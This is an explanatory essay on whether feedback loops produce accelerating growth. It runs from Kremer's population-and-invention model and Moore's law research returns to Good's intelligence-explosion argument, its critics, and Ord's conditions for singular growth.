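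A correlation between two things that both rise over time is weak evidence that one causes the other, so Kremer compared regions that had developed separately. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and cut several regions off from one another. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

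| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

When Columbus crossed the Atlantic, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the bone tools their ancestors had made. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the probability of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

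These odds rest on the assumption that only size could have put the regions in this order, but five cases are too few to separate its effect from that of climate, soil or the plants and animals available for farming. The model also fits the ranking better than the actual densities. When set to reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer's model gives 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the real figure. That setting also requires inventiveness about six times higher than his worldwide regression implies. The comparison makes it plausible that population drives invention, but doesn't establish how strongly.

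### A smooth curve or a few jumps

David Roodman updated the statistics for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was deciding how seriously to take the prospect of explosive growth. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) tracks the value of everything the world produces, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019. His equation includes chance, so a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes after it. In one of twenty simulated histories with the same starting point, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in some it has not exploded by AD 5000.

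Adding randomness to the model did not make infinity avoidable, as Roodman had hoped it would. Starting from the output of 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that none ever comes is negligible. That range reflects only the uncertainty in the estimates of the model's constants. It leaves out the spread of dates that random shocks would produce and the possibility that the model itself is wrong. The latter is the larger worry, and Roodman's own checks give grounds for it. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. Growth was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913 and has been surprisingly low since 1990, whereas the misses of a correct model would not come in runs.

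Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already described world output as a series of periods, each with steady exponential growth, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it is now moving towards a doubling time of about six years under industry. His model's average error was 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best doomsday-type curve. The comparison somewhat favours his model, because it has more constants to adjust.

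The data give little basis for choosing between the two. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. He found that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration. Using several data sets helps less than one would hope because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the population atlas of McEvedy and Jones for the centuries before 1500. Kremer relied on the same atlas, and Brad De Long, whose output series Hanson used, built on Kremer's work.

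The early acceleration in population growth depends on the estimate for AD 1. With 170 million people in that year, as in Kremer's main series, growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent a year between then and 1500. With 255 million, it instead falls from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. The higher figure is plausible, since Kremer's appendix includes rival estimates of 256 million for AD 14 and 300 million for AD 1.

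Those who defend a continuous acceleration concede much of this. The most detailed reply to Garfinkel accepts that the figures for AD 1 may be too noisy to use, but objects that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, where the records are better, and that three exponentials fit that period badly. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman allows that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. He adds that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output. He estimates that it rises with output to the power 0.55, which gives a feedback exponent of 1.55 and still implies a singularity. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems about right. The growth rate has certainly risen since the Middle Ages, but we don't know whether it had been rising smoothly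 for millennia.

The dispute matters less for forecasting than its length suggests. If growth comes in steps, there could be another one, and Hanson's extrapolation from the earlier steps gives an economy that doubles about every two weeks. That extrapolation rests on only two or three steps, so it is hardly more reliable than the doomsday date.

### Richer parents, fewer children

Whatever caused the acceleration, it stopped. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the successive doubling times of world output: 1,000 years up to AD 1000, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years. By Roodman's account, the population growth rate peaked a little earlier, at 2.1 per cent in 1968. It is now 0.83 per cent.

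Kremer's fuller model explains why a loop like this would end itself. If land's share of output is a third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per head constant. When technology improves by 0.1 per cent a year, population has to grow by only 0.3 per cent, which is easily achieved. When technology improves by 1 per cent, population has to grow by 3 per cent, faster than world population has ever grown. Population growth then can't keep up with technology, so income per head rises.

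At low incomes, people had more children as they grew richer, as Malthus would have expected, but at higher incomes they have fewer. Kremer mentions several likely reasons, including longer education and better wages for women, which make time spent raising children more costly. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the global average fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in the UN's 2024 revision, and the UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

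So rising output no longer made the population grow faster. If Kremer's estimates are roughly right, losing that link lowers the feedback exponent from 4 back towards 0.4. Steady growth then depends, as in Jones's model, on a growing supply of researchers.

### Workers that output can buy

If AI systems could do the work of scientists, companies could manufacture more researchers, which they cannot do now, and higher output would again lead to more minds that have ideas. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the hope that AI might convert money into researchers. AI Impacts observes in *Historical economic growth trends* that the limits fertility places on growth might not apply if machines could substitute for human labour, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion.

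In Kremer's model, AI could fully restore the feedback loop. Suppose AI workers can do everything people do, and each costs a fixed amount of output to build and run. Their owners will add more as long as another one produces more than it costs. This is Malthus's rule with running costs in place of subsistence. The number of AI workers would be proportional to A³, as the human population once was, and the feedback exponent would return to 4. Rising incomes would not discourage owners from adding workers, and a factory could build one in much less than the twenty years it takes to raise a person.

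Roodman gives a simpler example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and it invests its output in all four. Output is technology multiplied by the amount of the other inputs. Each input grows from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, while output grows from 1 to 4, then 36. The inputs match the numbers that the stepwise rule with a feedback exponent of 2 produced earlier. But in his simulations with natural resources, the boom uses up the resources and output then collapses.

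The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that fully automating the production of ideas with AI could make economic growth accelerate without limit. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), found it plausible that world output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some point this century.

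The main reply is that the tasks machines cannot do limit how much AI can speed up invention. Suppose a tenth of the work behind every invention still needs a person. If AI does the rest instantly and at no cost, the same number of people can produce at most ten times as many inventions. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) compares such tasks to the weak links of a chain. The limit rises as machines take over more of the remaining work, but that need not make growth accelerate. If the human share halves every decade, the limit doubles every decade, which is ordinary exponential growth. For the growth rate to keep rising, the human share would have to shrink by a larger percentage each decade, or disappear.

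In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs in the economy that the loop was restarting. He reasoned that if computers were increasingly able to replace other inputs, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital should be taking a growing share of income. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data are good evidence that cheap computing alone did not restart the loop. But they predate companies' use of AI systems that can write software or carry out research tasks, so they are of little use for judging the effect of machines that can stand in for researchers.

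The disagreement therefore depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. We cannot learn from world history whether automation will advance that fast, because every researcher the loop has produced so far has been a human who took about twenty years to grow up.

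## Computer chips and the research behind Moore's law

For decades, engineers have used existing chips to design new ones, which don't need twenty years to mature as people do. They lay out and test each design on a computer, and a faster computer can simulate a more complicated chip. If this kind of feedback were enough to make progress accelerate, progress in the chip industry should have accelerated.

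The usual measure of progress in computer chips is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny switches, and a chip with more of them can do more work. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by roughly three million. Economists put the growth rate at 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which is equivalent to 41 per cent compounded once a year.

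### Eighteen times the effort

Transistor density kept doubling at a steady rate only because the industry kept expanding its research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that maintaining this rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The estimate is based on research spending, using a method described in Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper. They added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, including early leaders such as Fairchild. To avoid counting rising wages as increased research effort, they divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired.

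In 2014 density was still doubling about every two years, even though research effort had grown eighteenfold. If a fixed number of researchers could always raise density by the same percentage each year, that increase in effort would have cut the doubling time to about six weeks. Growth per researcher had instead fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year, so the industry had to double its effort about every ten years to keep the same pace.

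### Returns to research

Charles Jones's research equation from 1995 allows a comparison between chips and other technologies:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is transistor density, L is research labour (the effective number of researchers) and δ is their productivity. The power λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is ¾ instead of 1, twice as many researchers make only 1.68 times as much progress. The power β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.2, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 13 per cent each time density doubles.

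Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. This stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of effort has to equal β times the growth rate of density. The returns to research, r, are therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that the two definitions of r agree when research effort and technology both grow exponentially. The technology doubles r times each time research effort doubles.

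For chips, r is 35/6.8, or about 5.1. Counting doublings gives the same answer, since density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014 while effort doubled just over four times. This is consistent with the working paper's summary table, which puts β at 0.2 assuming λ is 1. The growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β, so if λ were ¾, β would be about 0.15 and r would still be 5.1.

The result depends on whose research counts as work on Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and the last column below shows 35 divided by the growth rate of effort under each.

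| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's research, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| All research by chip firms, part of that by conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of one company, which did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Even so, r is well above 1 in every row.

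Chips are unusual in this respect. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, which makes r about 0.3. For corn yields, r is between 0.1 and 0.2. Growth per researcher fell faster in chips than in the whole economy because firms expanded chip research so quickly and chip density rose so far. But for each doubling of the technology, the difficulty of finding new ideas rose much more slowly in chips than in the whole economy.

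Chip density still became harder to improve. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three millionfold, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years. On this model, Moore's law followed a straight line because a growing supply of research came from outside the loop.

The value of 5 is a rough guide because the model assumes that research effort caused the progress, and the chip data are a poor test of that assumption. Bloom and colleagues treated density growth as constant, so there are no fast and slow years to compare with changes in effort. Any other input that grew by 6.8 per cent a year would produce the same r. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort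 has no effect. They also warn that a measure of effort can miss other inputs, such as better equipment.

### If chips did the research

The same estimate has a very different implication if chips can do the research themselves. Suppose that research labour rises in proportion to density, so that L is a constant times A. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β).

The feedback exponent p is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β (that is, when r is above 1). Ord derives this exponent for AI systems that do AI research. He notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec took the same approach decades ago to model AI labour speeding up Moore's law. For chips, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, p would be 1.8, compared with 0.8 for a fixed number of human researchers.

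Chip density rose three millionfold under Moore's law, and research effort had to grow eighteenfold to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Human effort had to keep growing to maintain the exponential, but much more slowly than the chips improved. If each doubling of density had also doubled the research labour, effort would have risen three millionfold as well.

With p at 1.8 and growth starting at the usual 35 per cent a year, the equation reaches infinity after about 3.6 years. That timetable is unrealistic because, in the equation, every improvement takes effect instantly. In the table, a new generation of chips instead takes over the research every two years, while λ stays at 1 and β at 0.2.

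| Year | Moore's law | Chips do the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 47 |
| 8 | 16 | 49,000 |

Almost nobody would notice for the first four years. The figures then grow extremely fast, though they remain finite at every date. They hold only if factories could make whatever the chips designed and no physical limit got in the way.

A more basic problem is that transistor density does not measure research ability. Even the value of r depends on the units. If we counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, the growth rate would be half as large and r would fall to about 2.5. The forecast would be the same, because research labour would then rise with the square of the new measure. Acceleration depends on how much more research people and machines can do when chips improve.

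### Has the growth rate itself been rising?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2004) argued in *Kurzweil's Law* that this feedback has been at work all along. In his view, people use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. It predicts a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate grows by a constant percentage, as in Ord's example of A × log A. According to Kurzweil, computing power per dollar doubled every three years in the early twentieth century and every year by its end.

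Some statistical evidence supports him. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six long series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant exponential rate in all six cases, but not super-exponential growth with falling doubling times.

This result falls short of confirming Kurzweil's law, because such long series cover several technologies, from mechanical devices to electronics. If growth sped up once, when electronics arrived, and was steady before and after, the test would still reject a constant rate over the whole period. The history of world output could likewise reflect either a smooth acceleration or a few jumps. Nagy and colleagues also question whether the past trends can last.

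Moore's law is weak evidence that technology that builds on itself keeps speeding up. For more than four decades after 1971, engineers designed chips on faster and faster computers and firms multiplied their research effort by 18, yet transistor density kept doubling about every two years. Bloom and colleagues mention a debate over whether the doubling had begun to slow. If it had, growth per researcher fell even further than they estimate.

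The Nvidia processors that Suleyman cites became 7.2 times as fast between 2020 and 2026, doubling in speed about every two years. The training job he describes became more than forty times as fast, doubling about every 13 months, though partly because of faster memory and better links between processors. Neither figure measures transistor density or computing power per dollar, so they can't show conclusively whether progress is still speeding up. But Kurzweil's law implies that the doubling time should have kept falling, and the faster of these two rates is still no faster than the one-year doubling he reported a quarter of a century ago.

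### Computers already help to design computers

In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam used this history to object to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam's example is Intel, where large teams of people and computers design the next microprocessor. Better processors make the design computers more powerful, which lets them take over more of the engineers' work. Intel therefore already had a direct feedback loop between its products and its own abilities, yet its percentage growth slowed as it got bigger. Naam concludes that positive feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth, because other forces slow it down.

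Robin Hanson has made a similar argument about self-improving AI. He points out that new ways of growing have opened up others before, so we need to ask how closely self-improving AI resembles those earlier cases.

Naam is right that a feedback loop is not enough to make progress accelerate. But Intel's growth is weak evidence for this, since a company can run out of customers while its products keep improving. Transistor density is better evidence, because its growth didn't accelerate either.

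The usual answer is that people remained the scarce input. Design software could check millions of connections, but engineers still had to decide what to build and solve the problems that the software couldn't. The industry's spending fits this account, because firms would have had little reason to raise their research effort eighteenfold if computers could have replaced researchers. Some of that money went on equipment, so the number of people may have risen less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, acknowledge that better chips have long powered better design tools. They argue that AI may contribute more to its own successors than chips did, because it could replace people in a growing share of research tasks.

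*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration in AI that can also be applied to chips. The direct effect of a technology's level on its own rate of improvement, plus the effect through its help with research, must exceed 1. The direct effect is 1 − β, which the paper describes as well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, citing Bloom and colleagues, whose chip data end in 2014. For chips, however, a β of 0.2 gives a direct effect of 0.8, which is not very far below 1, so computers' help with research would have had to add more than 0.2.

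For growth to speed up with constant research spending, the help that computers give to research would therefore have had to add only a little over 0.2. This means that a tenfold improvement in chips would have had to make the same staff as productive as a staff about 58 per cent larger. Density grew steadily even though research spending was rising fast, which suggests that computers contributed less than this.

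This also means that the usual estimate of r is probably too high, because it attributes to people some of the progress that better computers made possible. Suppose that 10 per cent better chips raise effective research effort by 1 per cent, and that 10 per cent more measured effort raises it by 9 per cent. Effective effort then grew by about 9.6 per cent a year instead of 6.8, and r falls from 5.1 to 3.6. That is still well above 1, but computers would have to contribute more than they would with an r of 5.1 before growth could accelerate.

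So the history of chips is good evidence that a technology can help build itself without taking off. It is much weaker evidence about machines that could do most of the research, because machines never did that in the chip industry. Economists now estimate r for AI software too, and the same question arises there.

Vinding doubts that people are the main constraint. He argues that even with a million times as many agents writing better software, progress would soon depend on making hardware and supplying energy. This worry applies especially to chips, because an AI system might design a new one in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to manufacture it. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, whereas a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately.

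Slow hardware might not prevent an acceleration if other fields moved quickly. Davidson and colleagues model research sectors that help one another, and higher output funds further research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. That is only about three generations of chips at two years each, so much of the acceleration would have to come from software.

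## A chain of machines, each designing the next

Computers helped chip engineers design better computers, but they never took over the engineers' job. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument about self-improving AI, which considers what would happen if machines did take over that job. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

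In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains how the argument continues past the first machine. If people build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can build something more intelligent than anything they could build, and so more intelligent than itself. The second machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it and to its successors. The chain continues unless something stops the machines from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

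### How much each machine has to gain

Even if every machine in a chain is more intelligent than the one that designed it, the total improvement can stay small. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total improvement never reaches 22 per cent, however long the chain gets.

Good's argument therefore depends on a premise about the size of the gains. The premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain of 10 per cent leads to another gain of 10 per cent, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. This is ordinary exponential growth per generation, as in the Fibonacci sequence.

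Chalmers doubts that the thesis could hold all the way to infinity, but the argument only requires it to hold for a hundred steps or so, and for one kind of AI system. It could also fail slightly without much effect. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is 1 per cent smaller than the one before (10, 9.9, 9.8). Intelligence still grows a hundredfold, after 65 generations instead of 49. If each gain is 5 per cent smaller than the one before, the total improvement levels off at about sevenfold. Intelligence can grow a hundredfold only if the gains shrink by no more than a little over 2 per cent each time, and it is hard to tell whether they would, because nobody has built these machines.

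### What a better designer adds

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in 2018, on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, that the gains might be far too small. His example was chess. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the programs' ratings on the Elo scale rose along a straight line. Designing machines might be similar, so that multiplying a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. In that case

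dA/dt = k log A,

and a machine has to square its ability to double its speed of improvement. At level 100 it improves twice as fast as at level 10, at level 10,000 four times as fast, and at level 100 million eight times as fast. Over a long time T, ability grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

Some readers objected, as Ord does, that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Felten answered in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that Elo is the natural measure, because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the U.S. Chess Federation spaces its classes of players evenly along it. Even if he is right about chess, the ratings show only how playing strength depends on computing power. Nobody was using the chess programs to design their successors, so the ratings don't show how much a better designer adds to the next machine.

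That second relationship matters a great deal. Suppose that performance as a designer rises only with the logarithm of ability, but that a better designer improves the next machine by a larger percentage instead of a larger fixed amount. Ability then grows at a rate of kA log A, the super-exponential example that Ord used. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year from a level where the logarithm is 1, ability multiplies by 4.7 in twenty years under the fixed-amount rule and by almost 600 under the percentage rule.

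Ord considers the second rule plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. He adds that ideas getting harder to find could easily cancel this effect. Felten says we can't know for sure whether machine design is like chess. His argument shows that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, but not that growth would be close to linear.

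### Gains that have to last

The philosopher David Thorstad broadened this criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He cites a survey that compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 millionfold in fifty years, yet hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

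One reply doesn't depend on any measure of intelligence. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, doubling the computing power can double the number of copies running, which doubles the research labour even if no copy is any cleverer. The copies may hinder one another, but this feedback is still much stronger than the chess ratings suggest.

Thorstad's more important objection is that growth would have to stay rapid until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is where the intelligence explosion he has in mind ends. Many quantities grow quickly for a while and then slow down. Research often becomes less productive as it advances. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that this decline comes from the problems and not from the people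 working on them, so artificial researchers would face it too.

Thorstad finds little in Chalmers's paper to counter this. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the example concerns intelligence at all, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

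Chalmers can answer the last point, because his argument works for any ability that makes a system better at building others with that same ability, and programming is a plausible example. The lack of evidence for lasting gains is harder to answer. Thorstad says that even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many generations. The earlier figures partly support him, since gains that shrink by 5 per cent a generation fall far short of a hundredfold improvement, though gains that shrink by 1 per cent do not.

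Thorstad also criticises a faster model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's equation, the speed of improvement is the effort put into a system divided by the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He assumes that the effort put in is proportional to the system's intelligence and the effort needed is inversely proportional to it, which gives a feedback exponent of 2. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

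Bostrom defends the second assumption by treating Moore's law as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly objects that research effort in chips rose eighteenfold, but this changes less than he suggests. Chip density rose about three millionfold over the same period, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 170,000, even though the effort per percentage gain increased. Replacing Bostrom's assumption with the chip figures lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, still well above 1. Thorstad's case against the model therefore depends mostly on his other objection, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware.

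His arguments give good reason to doubt that growth would stay explosive until machines were thousands of times as intelligent as people. They are weaker against the more modest claim that AI progress could be explosive for a limited period.

### Doublings that take two years, one year, six months

So far the chain has only counted generations, but faster machines could also shorten the time between them. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described this possibility in 1985. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time is

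2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so in the model computing speed passes every finite level before the end of year 4. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could gain either speed or intelligence without the other. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence both go to infinity in year 4.

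The series becomes impossible to believe by the twenty-first doubling, which would take about one minute. In that time, somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

The total time for all generations can be finite even if computers don't double in speed with each one. The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how much acceleration is enough. If a generation's speed grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is ten times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. This sum grows slowly but has no limit. A hundred generations take about ten years and a million take about 29. If speed instead grows with the square of the number, so that the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years.

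### Infinitely many generations in a finite time

Ord's August 2026 paper for Forethought turns these examples into a general theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds of the loop, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the gains in ability that they bring. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite.

To prove this, suppose first that ability passes every finite level before some date. Any finite number of rounds adds only a finite amount, so infinitely many rounds must finish before that date, and the sum of their times must be finite. The sum of the gains must be infinite, because otherwise ability would have an upper limit. Now suppose that the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. Every round then finishes before a fixed date, which is the start date plus the total time. Because the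 gains add up to infinity, for any finite level some round takes ability past it, and that round finishes before the fixed date.

If the generation time is fixed, growth can never be singular, however large the gains. If each generation takes a year, only ten finish in ten years, and ten finite gains add up to a finite number. The same holds if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum.

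Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes time 1/n and multiplies ability A by 2 to the power A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n¹·⁰¹, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to ability. Only the second case is singular. Yet if ability starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, ability in the first case is a number with 620 digits after 25 months. In the second case it reaches only about 70 by year 50, after about 4 × 10²⁹ rounds, and goes to infinity around year 101. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore doesn't help much in predicting how fast it will be at any date that matters.

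Felten missed this distinction. He argued that growth could not literally become infinite, and treated growth faster than exponential as ruled out too. In Ord's account, growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is the normal result of a strong feedback loop whose rounds take time.

Generation time and doubling time are also easy to confuse. Suppose every round takes a year and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time within a round falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, and it will keep falling towards zero if the pattern continues. Growth is super-exponential, but ability doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, because each round still takes a year.

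### How short can a generation get?

The table uses a worked example to show the role of generation time. Each generation is 20 per cent more able than the last, and the first takes twelve months. In the second column, every later generation also takes twelve months. In the third, generation time falls in inverse proportion to ability, so it drops to ten months after the first 20 per cent gain, but it never goes below three months. The last column follows the same rule without the three-month minimum.

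| Year | Fixed at 12 months | Shrinking to a floor of 3 months | Shrinking with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 10.7 | no finite value |
| 8 | 4.30 | 46.0 | – |
| 10 | 6.19 | 198 | – |

With a fixed generation time, ten generations fit into ten years and ability grows about sixfold. With a floor of three months, the eight generations before the floor take about four and a half years, during which growth is faster than exponential. After that, the machines improve by 20 per cent every three months, or 107 per cent a year, and by year 10 ability has grown about 200-fold. With no floor, the generation times add up to 12/(1 − 1/1.2) = 72 months, so ability in the model goes to infinity at year 6.

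At year 5, the third and fourth columns are still identical, so even perfect measurements of ability would not reveal whether a floor was coming. Yet the floor's level largely determines later growth. Ability grows 22-fold in ten years with a floor of six months, and about 200,000-fold with a floor of one month.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. AI developers can improve their systems through many loops of very different lengths. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of useful changes if everything else stayed the same. Ord suggests that requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times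 might be good policy.

He expects that an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain. It would become super-exponential as AI shortened the time between generations, then exponential again, at a much higher rate, once that time could get no shorter. Finally, it would level off as ability approached a ceiling.

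Even a perfect reasoner would face a ceiling, because it would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict everything. Progress could stop long before machines reasoned perfectly, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. An explosion that ended early might produce machines far less capable than the nearly omniscient ones that some discussions assume.

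Chess is a simple example of a ceiling on performance, because no player can do better than perfect play. Felten reasoned that a program that errs on 1 per cent of its moves plays about half of its fifty-move games perfectly. It therefore scores at least a quarter of the points against a perfect player, so its rating is at most 200 Elo points below perfect play. He cited an estimate that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. The best programs of 2018 were already rated 3400 or 3500.

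### A reproduction number for improvements

Ord's theorem concerns the whole future of a feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, instead asks what happens to one small improvement as its effects pass through the loop. His answer resembles the reproduction number of a disease, the number of people that each patient infects. An improvement that leads to a larger improvement in the next round spreads, and one that leads to a smaller improvement fades. He writes the number as

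R = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of AI research, and χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. Together they make up the feedback gain, while σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI could make research 0.6 per cent more productive, but half of that benefit is lost before it reaches the next system. If the same improvement makes further research 0.2 per cent less productive, R is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and small improvements amplify. If it makes further research 0.4 per cent less productive, R is 0.75 and they fade. The term σ corresponds to β in the economist Charles Jones's research equation, so the condition for amplification is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues give for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI did all the research and none of the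 benefit were lost, R would equal λ/β, the returns to research.

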